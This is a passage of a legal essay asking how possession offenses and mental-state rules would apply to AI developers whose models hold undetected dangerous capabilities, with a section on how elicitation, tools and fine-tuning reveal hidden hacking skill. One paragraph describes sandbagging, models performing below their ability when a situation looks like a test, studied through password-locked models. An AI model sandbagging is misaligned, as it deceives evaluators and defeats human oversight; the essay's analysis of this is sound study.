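# Knowing Possession and Strict Liability as Models for Undetected AI Capabilities

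## Possession offenses, mental states and the case of the unaware developer

Possession offenses punish people for having a thing, such as a drug, a weapon or stolen goods, whether or not they use it. For most of these offenses, the prosecution must prove that the holder knew the thing was there, and often that the holder knew what it was. Some regulatory offenses instead carry strict liability, so a court can convict without proof of any mental state about at least one element of the offense. The difference matters when someone holds a dangerous thing without realizing it is dangerous, as AI developers can. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practicing lawyers, AI models can show capabilities their creators did not expect, and this unpredictability arguably protects developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge. Legislators who wanted to ban the possession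 of dangerous models would have to decide whether to keep that protection.

### Possession as an act

English and American criminal law punishes conduct, and having a thing is hard to describe as conduct. A carpenter possesses the knife in his toolbox even while he is asleep. Dubber (2001), in *Policing Possession*, describes possession as a state of being and traces the difficulty back to English judges, who threw out possession charges under the common law (judge-made law) because the charges alleged no act. The same judges accepted possession charges when Parliament had created the offense by statute. Legislatures have since created many such offenses. Dubber counted at least 153 in New York law, and one in every five prison or jail sentences imposed by New York courts in 1998 was for possession.

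Most American states now have some version of the rule on possession in the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for criminal legislation that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted in 1962. Under section 2.01(4), possession is an act if the possessor knowingly procured or received the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have been able to end the possession.

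Knowingly receiving a thing is an ordinary voluntary act. Keeping it after becoming aware that one controls it is treated as an omission, a failure to get rid of it, and an omission is criminal only if the law imposed a duty to act. According to the explanatory note, a law that makes possession a crime implies a duty to give the thing up as soon as one is aware of it. Dubber is skeptical because courts usually require a specific and unambiguous duty before they punish someone for doing nothing, and this duty has to be inferred from the offense it is supposed to support. He accepts, though, that this objection alone does not defeat possession statutes.

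The rule protects a person whose bag contains a knife that a stranger slipped into it. She has not committed an act of possession until she has found the knife and had time to hand it over. The rule gives much less protection to someone who knows about the object but misunderstands it. Hawaii copied section 2.01(4) almost word for word, and the official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Voluntary act includes possession* explains that the "thing possessed" is the physical object itself. Whether the holder knew about the object's qualities is a separate question of mens rea, the mental state that an offense requires.

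### The ladder of mental states

New York's former ban on gravity knives can be used to compare the mental states. The ban covered any knife whose blade comes out by gravity or centrifugal force and then locks in place. Police tested knives by flicking the wrist, and many ordinary folding work knives opened. Suppose a carpenter carries one. The fact that makes his knife illegal is that it opens with a flick, and section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code defines four ways he could be at fault about that fact.

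A person who possesses a knife acts with purpose if he is aware that it flicks open, or believes or hopes that it does. He may have shopped for one that would. He acts with knowledge if he is aware that it flicks open, even if he wanted it only for cutting Sheetrock and would have been happy with a stiffer hinge. The drafters also count awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.

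The carpenter is reckless if the hinge has worn loose, the blade has twice swung out as he pulled the knife from his pocket, and he realizes that it would probably fail the police test but carries it anyway. Under the code, he must consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. He is negligent if the only difference is that the risk never occurs to him, though it should have. Negligence under the code also requires a gross deviation, which is more than a plaintiff normally has to show in a civil negligence suit.

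Strict liability requires no culpable mental state, not even negligence. Suppose the law bans knives that can be flicked open, and a carpenter carries a knife with a tight hinge. The carpenter has always opened it with two hands and has had no reason to think it could open any other way. If an officer with a practiced wrist can flick it open, the carpenter is guilty under strict liability.

Something close to this happened to Elliot Parrilla, a tradesman whom New York police stopped for a traffic infraction in February 2011. He told the officer who patted him down that he had a knife in his pocket. At trial he testified that he had bought it at a large retail store in the Bronx, had used it that day to cut tiles, and had never flicked it open. All seven judges of the New York Court of Appeals upheld his conviction in *People v Parrilla* (2016), for which he had been sentenced to two and a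 half to five years. The prosecution had to prove that he knew he had a knife, but not that he knew it met the definition of a gravity knife.

So a single offense can require knowledge of the object but impose strict liability for what the object could do, as Parrilla's did. Lawyers therefore analyze an offense element by element. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code sets default rules for statutes that are unclear about mental states. If a statute names one mental state without saying which elements it covers, that mental state applies to all the material ones. If a statute names none, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. The code allows strict liability only for violations, which are not crimes and can be punished with a fine but not prison. Those rules would not allow a prison term like Parrilla's, which rested on strict liability for what his knife could do.

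### Knowing the item, its character and the law

A holder may be ignorant of three things. The carpenter may not know that the knife is in his pocket, which is ignorance of the item. He may know he has the knife but not that it flicks open, which is ignorance of its character, the features that make it prohibited. Or he may know both but not that New York bans such knives, which is ignorance of the law.

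American states mostly agree that a defendant must know he has the item, but they disagree about whether he must also know its character. New York did not require that knowledge for gravity knives. Hawaii's courts held in a 2000 firearms case that a defendant must know he has the object and be at least reckless about its being a firearm. A model jury instruction from New Jersey Courts requires the prosecution to prove more, since it defines possession as knowing, intentional control "accompanied by knowledge of its character." At the federal level, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994) read a requirement of such knowledge into a machine-gun statute that did not mention it.

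Ignorance of the law seldom excuses anyone. Under section 2.02(9) of the Model Penal Code, the prosecution need not prove that the defendant knew the conduct was an offense or understood what the law means or how it applies, unless the offense or the Code provides otherwise. One practical reason is that a person who knows the facts can look up the rule or ask a lawyer, while someone unaware of the facts has no reason to do so. A general defense would also favor people who avoid reading the law, and prosecutors would have trouble disproving it. The Code allows narrow exceptions, such as when the government never published the statute or when the defendant reasonably relied on an official statement that later proved wrong.

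Knowing what a substance is can be hard to separate from knowing its legal status. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts," drugs with effects similar to those of cocaine and methamphetamine, and said he did not know that federal law regulated them as analogues of controlled substances. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could prove the required knowledge by showing either that he knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was, even if he did not know its legal status. Someone who knowingly sells heroin is guilty even if he does not know that heroin is on the federal list, because he knows every fact that makes the sale illegal.

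Chief Justice John Roberts did not accept that last step. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan or hydrocodone, is a controlled substance (hydrocodone is). In his view, the defendant must know that the substance is controlled, much as a person who receives stolen goods must know that they were stolen but need not know that receiving them is a crime.

The same ambiguity would come up with AI. Suppose a law bans models that give attackers "material" help, and a developer's tests show that its model gives some help. If the developer decides that this help isn't material, it knows the facts but may have misjudged how the law classifies them. Under the majority's reasoning in *McFadden*, that mistake is probably no excuse. A developer that never saw such a result doesn't know what its model can do, and only this kind of ignorance raises the hard question about mental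 states.

### Criminal liability, civil liability and who must prove what

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, and can send people to prison. In a civil case, a private party or a government agency sues for money or a court order, and usually needs to show only that its version is more likely than not. Strict liability in criminal law removes a mental state that prosecutors would otherwise have to prove. In civil law, it lets an injured person recover without proving fault, so it applies only when someone has been injured.

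Most criminal charges against manufacturers have also involved harm. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives had known about the flaw and disregarded it. The jury acquitted. Just Security also recounts that Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging the company whose self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and charged the backup driver instead. A possession offense requires no harm, so a developer could commit it on the day training ended, months before anyone could sue.

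The burden of proof can matter as much as the choice of mental state. A reverse burden makes the defendant prove innocence on some point, such as lack of knowledge. Under a weaker rule, the defendant only has to produce some evidence, and the prosecution must then disprove the defense. Washington State had a reverse burden for drug possession until 2021. A jail officer found methamphetamine in Shannon Blake's jeans, and she testified that a friend had bought the jeans secondhand and given them to her two days before her arrest. The trial judge made no finding that she knew about the drugs, but convicted her because she had failed to prove her possession "unwitting." In *State v. Blake*, the state's supreme court struck the statute down, noting that no other state made drug possession a felony without requiring any mental state and that the penalty ran to five years. A developer under a similar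 rule would have to prove from its test records and internal messages that nobody had known about the capability, which is harder to prove for hundreds of employees than for one person.

### Weights, capabilities and elicitation

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does. They are stored as files that anyone with access can copy, so a law could treat them as an object that someone possesses. The developer made the files and knows it has them, but it cannot open them and read a list of what the model can do.

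A model's capabilities are the things it can do, such as writing working software or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. A latent capability is one that the model has, or would show after modest further work, but that its developer has not elicited or recognized. A ban on models with a certain capability defines the banned item by its function, as New York's gravity knife law did. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, contrasted that law with the state's ban on "Kung Fu stars," which depends on what the object is designed for. An object's function is harder to know in advance than its intended use. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Judge Paul Crotty, who ruled in March 2019 that a Connecticut man could carry a common folding knife in New York, complained that wear or modification could turn a lawful knife into a gravity knife. The state repealed the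 ban that May (Associated Press, 2019), so the rule in Parrilla's case no longer applies to gravity knives.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, surrounding software or further training. How much a tester finds depends partly on the tester. Knife tests in New York had the same problem. In Judge Crotty's case, Joseph Cracco said that his arresting officer needed four or five flicks to lock the blade open, according to the opinion at the Caselaw Access Project, and the law set no limit on the number of tries. The Legal Aid Society wrote that one client's freedom had depended on whether an officer was skilled enough to force the knife open. With a model, a determined attempt can take weeks more specialist work than a casual one. Further training also changes the model's weights, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the tester discovered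 the capability or added it.

### The working case

Some real statutes and bills already attach mental states to duties concerning AI models. Suppose instead that a legislature makes it a crime to possess an AI model that can materially help an attacker cause mass harm, and that the statute does not mention any mental state. A developer trains a model with this capability and keeps the weights on its own servers. Nobody has misused it yet. Five variations on these facts follow.

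| Version | What happened at the developer |
| --- | --- |
| A | It tested for the capability to the standard of the time and found nothing. |
| B | It ran no test for this capability. |
| C | It saw warning signs and dropped the follow-up test. |
| D | One of its evaluators saw the capability, but nobody told those in charge. |
| E | It learned of the capability after releasing the model. |

In every version the developer knows that it has the model, and ignorance of the statute would be no defense. The versions differ only in what the developer knows about the model's character. Under strict liability, the developer would be guilty in all five versions, even in A, where it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it would probably not be guilty in A, but it would be guilty in B if leaving out the test was a gross departure from what a reasonable developer would have done. That depends heavily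 on what other developers were testing for at the time.

Recklessness, the Model Penal Code's default when a statute names no mental state, fits C best, because the developer had warning signs of a risk and disregarded them. The developer in B was not reckless unless someone there thought about the danger and skipped the test anyway. If the statute required knowledge, the prosecution in C would have to show that the people who dropped the test thought the capability highly probable and did not actually believe it was absent. A few odd results may not be enough to prove that. In D, one employee plainly knows about the capability, but it is harder to say whether that employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

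Before the discovery, E resembles A or B, depending on how the developer tested. Afterward the developer knows what it has, and if it keeps the model, it satisfies even a knowledge requirement. If it published the weights, it can delete its own copy but cannot recall everyone else's.

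## How a capability goes undetected and what testing can show

A developer learns what its model can do by setting it tasks and marking the results. To test for hacking ability, staff write a prompt, connect the model to software that lets it run commands, limit the number of steps it may take, and check whether it broke into the target. Each of these choices affects the score. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the setup may have been too weak to bring it out, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe how the capability was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration."

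Many of the published measurements come from hacking, where success is easy to check because the attack either works or doesn't. Testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or decode a file to recover a hidden string. Nobody can safely check a biological weapons test by carrying out the final step, so the gaps measured in hacking may not apply to every kind of mass harm.

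### Prompts, tools and further training

Small, inexpensive changes to the setup can raise a score a lot. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent (a model plus the software that lets it act) without outside help. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model that is weak by the standards of late 2026, and attempted 36 challenges from a competition for high school students. It solved 58% of them on average in a single try. The paper then tested five ways to improve the agent: giving it more tries, allowing it more steps per try, having it rewrite its own prompt after each failure, having it redesign its own workflow, and training it further on its own successes. With eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, costing less than $36, the best of these methods raised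 the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point, to above 80%.

Rewriting the prompt helped the most. This added one step between tries, in which the model used the record of its last failure to write a better prompt. Some of the gain came from retrying, since an agent allowed ten tries gets credit if any of them works. An attacker can also retry freely when taking apart a program on his own computer, but not when a login page locks the account after a few failures.

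After training on only 33 of its own successful attempts, the model did better on challenges it had not seen. Wei and colleagues also report that OpenAI had given its o3 model 12 tries per challenge and Anthropic had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30, but neither company had the model rewrite its prompts, revise its workflow or train on its successes. A developer that copied those tests in early 2025 could fairly say that it had tested to the standard of the time, as in version A of the working case, and still have missed a capability it would have found by spending another $36.

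A missing tool can hide much of an AI system's ability. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two hacking competitions that they opened to AI agents in March 2025. Their employer, Palisade Research, entered an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code. In the first competition, where every challenge could be completed on one computer, it solved 19 of 20. In the second, it solved 5 of 62, while a rival agent solved 20. The second set was harder, and about two-thirds of its challenges required contact with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to handle. Anyone who saw only the second result would have badly underestimated Palisade's agent.

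The first competition also gives some idea of how much money and work elicitation takes. Petrov and Volkov chose the challenges so that one of their own agents would probably solve about half. That agent solved 14 of the 20, and four of the seven AI entries solved 19. The total prize fund was $7,500. One of those four teams had spent about 500 hours developing its software, while another, a single participant, had spent 17 hours.

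Published tests have underestimated models' capabilities by wide margins. Meta's researchers reported that models succeeded at 5% of one kind of memory attack and 24% of a harder kind. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, raised those figures to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent. On another well-known set of challenges, OpenAI's GPT-4o went from a reported 40% to 92% after five weeks of work, with no change to the model itself.

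Safety training can mask an ability too. A model that refuses to write attack code gets the same score as one that can't write it, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends testing models without safety measures that suppress their capabilities. A model may also perform below its ability when its situation looks like a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this problem by training models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Testing with ordinary prompts would have missed the hidden ability, but further training on a few good demonstrations often brought it back.

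### Abilities that nobody aimed for

Testers look for abilities they expect, so they may miss one that nobody tried to create. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently, which also help a model patch flaws.

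The ability to write exploits, meaning code that uses a software flaw to take control, rose abruptly between models. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found an improvement over earlier models in its own tests. Mythos Preview needed little prompting. Anthropic's usual prompt was about a paragraph long and essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability in a program.

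Anthropic knew its model could hack because it was already testing for that ability. A developer with no security staff could have trained the same model for office work and never tested it for hacking, which would put that developer in version B.

Removing the obvious training material doesn't show that a model lacks a capability either. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text and other data. As post-training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security content scattered through its general data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model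 practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which seems a little generous because somebody had included those security tasks in the training.

Moonshot intended to publish the weights and said it did not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability," in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It removed the security material from both places and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint and three attempts to run code of its choosing. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A version trained with the security material solved 90.5%,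 and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

The new training added about 57 percentage points, and filtering out security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or one-sixth. The rest of the gain probably came from general coding practice, though the filter may also have missed some security material. Moonshot knows about the 81% because it ran the test. A developer that filtered its data the same way but skipped the test might sincerely have believed that its model could not do much harm.

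### Changes after release

A developer's accurate assessment of its model can also become wrong after release. Other companies fine-tune released models (train them further for a particular job) or build new software around them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that this can unintentionally increase a model's dangerous capabilities. For example, a company that trains a model to debug its own software may also make the model better at finding flaws in other people's software. The original developer is unlikely to predict every such change, and the company that makes the change may know too little about the underlying model to recognize the danger, so neither may know that the model has become more dangerous.

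New techniques have the same effect without any change to the weights. Someone may discover a better way to prompt a model, or a way to let it work for longer, after thousands of people have downloaded it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives this as a reason for serious elicitation before a wide release, because a later discovery could show that the developer released the model without adequate safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards then, but one that has published the weights has much less power to restrict access or monitor use.

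Whether a modification revealed a capability or added it may depend on how much work the modification took. Most people would probably say the model had the ability all along if 33 examples and a few dollars of computing are enough, but it is more natural to say the modifier added it if he spends months training the model on new data. An early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, counted capabilities that a model would gain from modification after training, but did not make clear how much modification was too much.

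### What zero successes can show

Suppose the developer in version A ran its test 300 times and the model failed every time. This result supports a weaker claim than "the model can't do it", and we can work out that weaker claim with simple arithmetic.

Let *p* be the chance that the model succeeds on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. With *p* at 1%, that comes to about 5%, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would still pass the whole test about one time in twenty. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of *p* where a clean result becomes that unlikely:

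(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

This is the 95% upper bound, so any lower rate, including zero, is also consistent with the result. For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of failures gives approximately the same bound.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound per attempt | Successes this allows in a million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 | 7% | about 70,000 |
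| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

Even a 1% success rate matters when a model is widely used. If people made a million attempts at the same task, a test of 300 attempts with no successes would still be consistent with up to about 10,000 successes. An attacker who can retry 300 times at a 1% success rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success. Anthropic paid just under $20 per run in one of its searches for software flaws, and at that price the test would cost nearly $60 million.

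Small tests often miss rare successes. If Opus 4.6's "several hundred" attempts on Firefox were 400, its two successes make a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 attempts would have had about a 60% chance of seeing only failures.

British and American government testers published a clean result of this kind for Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's filtered model. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 failed to take control in any of 41 tasks involving V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of such flaws, the bound on Kimi K3's success rate would be 7%, but only for flaws in V8. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the model got through 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated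 attack on a corporate network. It also solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own test, which used flaws in other software.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a model's attempts often aren't. Wei and colleagues found that when they trained their model for longer on its own successes, its solutions became less varied and extra tries helped less. Suppose a test consists of 30 tries at each of ten tasks, and the model does much the same thing each time it tries a given task. The testers then have something closer to ten independent observations than 300, and with ten the bound is 26%.

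Even a perfect sample covers only the setup that produced it. The chance *p* belongs to a particular model with a particular prompt, set of tools and limit on steps. Changing the prompt creates a new *p*, for which the testers have no attempts. An agent that cannot contact other machines will fail any challenge that requires it, however many times they run it. Each failure moves the bound closer to zero, but the agent starts to succeed once someone adds the missing function. The carpenter who always opened his knife with two hands had the same kind of evidence, and he could not have learned from even ten thousand such openings what happens when an officer flicks the blade.

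More repetitions can't fix this, so testers need other methods, such as making the task easier than a real attack. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) compares tests by how much they can detect and how burdensome they are to run. HonestCyberEval, which is relatively easy to run, shows the model the faulty lines of code and lets it try repeatedly. A real attacker wouldn't have this help, so a model that fails with it probably couldn't succeed without it. BountyBench complements this test by covering more stages of an attack and staying closer to a security expert's work, which lets it pick up abilities that a narrower test would miss.

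Testers can also match the effort of a likely attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to fine-tune the model, connect it to tools, optimize its prompts and run several copies together. The reviewers scored this part of the company's framework at 75%. They wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers would have and how much computing power the company would use for fine-tuning.

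Nobody has settled how much effort developers should put into eliciting a model's capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so elicitation has no natural end point. A developer could put in more skilled effort than any attacker would, but the paper calls this probably too conservative and describes the right amount as an open question. A statute that required "adequate" testing would leave judges to decide how much effort is enough.

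### Four grades of ignorance

"The developer did not know" can therefore describe several quite different situations, and a legislature might reasonably want to treat them differently.

A capability may be undiscoverable at the time of testing, whatever the budget, because the technique that brings it out does not yet exist. This is the most sympathetic form of version A, but it is hard to prove. A court would have to work out which methods were available on the day of the test, and the route to a capability tends to look obvious once someone has found it.

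Many more capabilities can probably be found with enough money or work, which might mean $36 of computing, 17 hours of one person's time or five weeks of a research team's. Hindsight can also make a search look cheaper than it was. One of Anthropic's runs with Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That run cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand that together cost just under $20,000, and Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. A prosecutor who told a jury that the developer could have found the capability for $50 would be understating the cost. The developer in version A may have searched and stopped too early, while the one in version B never searched, but perhaps either could have found the same capability.

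A capability is suspected when someone at the developer has seen a sign of it but has not confirmed it, as in version C. The sign could be two working exploits in several hundred attempts, or a hacking score that was climbing steadily when the developer stopped measuring it before the end of training. Suspicion ranges from unease over one odd result to near certainty, which can count as knowledge under the Model Penal Code.

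Finally, someone may know about the capability. In version D, an evaluator on the developer's own staff knows, but it could be a contractor, a customer or a stranger. Project Zero's researchers knew that models could carry out the memory attacks while the published success rate was 5%. If an outsider finds a capability and keeps quiet, the developer learns nothing, but it can no longer claim that nobody could have found it.

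## Whether a person possesses contents they do not know about

In versions A and B of the working case, the developer knows that it has the weights but not that they can help an attacker. Similarly, someone carrying a closed box knows about the box but may not know what is in it. Courts have often had to decide whether such a person possesses the contents. If a capability is like the contents of a box, a developer that doesn't know about the capability may not possess it, and a court could acquit even if the statute requires no mental state beyond possession.

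### The parcel under the counter

The leading English decision is *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In November 1966 a police officer stopped Reginald Warner in his van and found a case of scent bottles and another case holding 20,000 amphetamine tablets. Warner said he regularly collected scent from a man called Bill at a café, and that the café's owner had told him a parcel from Bill was under the counter. He said he found two parcels there and assumed both contained scent.

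The statute made it unlawful for a person to have certain drugs "in his possession" and, like the statute in the working case, did not mention a mental state. The trial judge told the jury that Warner was guilty if he had control of the box, and that his ignorance of its contents could only reduce his sentence. According to Lord Reid's speech in the House of Lords, the jury took three minutes to convict, and Warner was sentenced to two years in prison.

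Four of the five law lords agreed that the offense was "absolute", so the prosecution did not have to prove a guilty mind. But a different majority of three held that "possession" itself requires some knowledge, so the prosecution had to prove that Warner possessed the tablets as well as the parcel. He still lost, because those three thought any properly instructed jury would have convicted him.

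Lord Pearce said the jury should have heard that a person does not possess a thing he doesn't know exists, such as a packet that someone slips into his bag. A person who accepts a parcel normally accepts its contents too, but he can cast doubt on this by showing that he was completely mistaken about them and would have refused them if he had known what kind of thing they were. A mistake about their quality does not help him, so if he thinks his heroin tablets are aspirin, he still possesses heroin. Pearce thought the same would be true if he took them for sweets. But if he thought a parcel of tablets contained scent, he could be acquitted.

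It is hard to say why sweets and heroin differ only in quality while scent and amphetamines differ in kind. Pearce conceded that the distinction was a question of degree and trusted juries to draw it sensibly. He also mentioned an 1885 case in which a man accepted a coin that he and the giver both took for a shilling, but which was a sovereign, worth twenty times as much. Fourteen judges split evenly over whether he took possession of the sovereign when he received it or only when he discovered what it was.

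Lord Guest, who dissented on this point, called the distinction metaphysical. He couldn't see how a man could knowingly have a parcel without also having what is in it. He asked why, if the prosecution must prove that the accused knew about the contents, it should not also have to prove that he knew their quality, since the statute bans particular drugs. He added that the majority's rule would help a dealer who hid his drugs in a package but not someone who carried them openly for a harmless reason.

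### The chance to look inside

Pearce gave much weight to whether the holder could have looked inside. Someone who is entitled to open a package and doesn't do so at the first opportunity takes the risk of what is in it, and a jury may infer that he accepted the contents. The same applies to someone who suspects something is wrong and doesn't check.

Lord Wilberforce described a business that stores packages for a fee. It has no right to open them, so it possesses the packages but not their contents. He contrasted this with a man who takes a package from a stranger at an unusual meeting place and gets no satisfactory explanation. A jury might well find that this man possesses whatever is inside. In a similar recent Scottish case, Stuart McMillan picked up a package in his van for someone he did not know, and it contained a shotgun. Scottish Legal News' *Man found with unlicensed shotgun in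 back of van loses appeal* reports that McMillan unsuccessfully argued that the jury was not entitled to infer that he knew what was in it.

A cloud company that holds a customer's encrypted weights is in much the same position as Wilberforce's storage business. The developer's position is different because it made the weights and can test them whenever it likes. In version B, the developer resembles a man who drives around with a box that he could have opened at any time but did not.

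In version A the developer tested the model, but testing may not reveal everything a model can do, whereas opening a parcel usually shows what is in it. A bureau with a secret drawer is a closer comparison. Warner's lawyers relied on two cases, from 1802 and 1841, in which someone found money in such a drawer. They argued that having the bureau did not amount to having the money until someone found it. Both cases are about theft law, so they don't settle what a possession statute means, but they suggest that a person can search a container honestly and still not possess everything in it.

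A prosecutor could reply that Pearce asked whether the holder had a reasonable opportunity to learn what the contents were, and that the developer could have had one by spending another $36 on computing. The strength of that reply depends on whether a competent tester at the time would have known to spend the $36.

### Parliament and the Canadian court

Two weeks after the decision in Warner's case, a member of Parliament asked James Callaghan, the Home Secretary, whether he would change the law. Callaghan announced a full review of drug possession, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Dangerous drugs* (1968). Lord Pearce had already proposed that Parliament make anyone with physical possession of drugs guilty unless he proved that he was unaware of their nature or had a reasonable excuse.

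Section 28 of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* adopted much of that idea. The accused has a defense if he proves that he "neither knew of nor suspected nor had reason to suspect" a fact that the prosecution must establish. The same test applies if he believed the substance was not a controlled drug at all, but mistaking one controlled drug for another is normally no defense. The words "reason to suspect" make this similar to a negligence test, because a defendant who honestly suspected nothing still loses if a reasonable person would have been suspicious.

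The effect on the container cases became clear in *R v McNamara* (1988). McNamara was carrying a cardboard box on his motorcycle and said he thought it held pornographic or pirate videos. It held 20 kilograms of cannabis resin. The Court of Appeal's *R v Lambert & Ors* (2000) restates the rule from that case. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the box had something in it, but not that he knew what. Videos and cannabis are different kinds of thing on any ordinary view, yet a person in McNamara's position possesses the cannabis. His mistake matters only when he raises the defense, and the Court of Appeal thought this reasonable because defendants so often say that they expected pornography or gold. (In 2001 the House of Lords held that requiring the accused to prove the section 28 defense, rather than merely raise it with evidence, violated the presumption of innocence, according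 to a summary by LCCSA, a London solicitors' association.)

English firearms law was stricter. In *Regina v Steele* (1993), a man was guilty of having an unlicensed gun because he knew there was something in his holdall, even though he did not know what.

Canada's Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Beaver v The Queen* (1957). The accused said he believed that a package of drugs contained something innocent. The court held, by three votes to two, that custody of the package was not enough for possession and that he should be acquitted if his belief was honest. Alexi's *What is the requirement of knowledge for possession of a firearm?* quotes a 2016 Ontario ruling that states the modern rule. The accused must know that he has physical custody of the thing and must know what it is.

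So to prove possession, a Canadian prosecutor has to prove a kind of knowledge that English drug law deals with mainly through a defense. The penalty may explain some of the difference. Pearce noted that the Canadian statute set a minimum punishment, which he thought a strong reason to require knowledge, whereas an English judge could decline to impose any penalty in a deserving case. A long mandatory sentence for possessing a dangerous model would strengthen the argument for the Canadian rule.

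### Files that the owner cannot see or open

Computers store a lot that their owners never look at. A web browser automatically saves pages in a folder called the cache so that they load faster on the next visit. The FBI found more than 15,000 images of child sexual abuse on John Kuchinski's computer. He accepted responsibility for 110 of them, and the rest were in his browser's cache.

In *United States of America v. John Charles Kuchinski* (2006), the 9th Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Kuchinski did not possess the images in his computer's cache because no evidence showed that he knew the cache existed or had tried to open it. Charging him with possessing them, the court wrote, "turns abysmal ignorance into knowledge." His conviction stood, but the court vacated his 70-month sentence because the trial judge had counted the cached images in setting it.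 The court distinguished an earlier defendant, who did possess the images in his cache because he had known about it and had deleted files from it.

A person may also know about a file but be unable to retrieve it. In *R v Porter* (2006), police found 3,575 still images and 40 films on two computers belonging to Ross Porter, who worked in information technology. He had deleted 875 of the stills and emptied the recycle bin. He could have downloaded software to recover them, but he didn't have it. The other 2,700 survived only as traces in a photo program, and retrieving them required equipment that the US government did not make available to the public.

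The trial judge reasoned that Porter possessed the hard drives and therefore every file on them. The Court of Appeal rejected this and quashed his convictions for possession. It compared a file that its owner can't retrieve to a paper photograph that he has destroyed, according to the judgment trewmte reposted on a digital forensics forum in *Deleted data may not amount to possession*. Whether a deleted file is beyond a user's control depends on the user, so a jury may find that a skilled user with the right software still controls it and that a novice does not. The court also expected the answer to change as software improved and more people learned to use it.

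In *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018), the Court of Appeal combined these rules into a test of practical access. Okoro had received illegal videos through WhatsApp, and some were in a password-protected folder on his phone. He said that he had not asked for them and had not watched some of them. The court held that a person possesses a digital file if he can access it and knows that he has either the file or a group of files that includes it. He need not have opened it. If he did not know what it showed, he can use a statutory defense by proving that he had not seen it and had no cause to suspect that it was indecent.

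The Court of Appeal compared this to an earlier case about a man with a bag of DVDs. He knew he had the DVDs but said he didn't know what was on them, and the prosecution did not need to prove that he knew their contents. The court added that it would be impossible to prove that a person knew everything stored on a modern device.

An AI developer's position is closer to Okoro's than to Kuchinski's. The developer knows about the file of weights and can run the model at any time. Kuchinski's case helps the developer only if a court treats the capability as a separate file that the developer did not know was there.

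### Contents or quality

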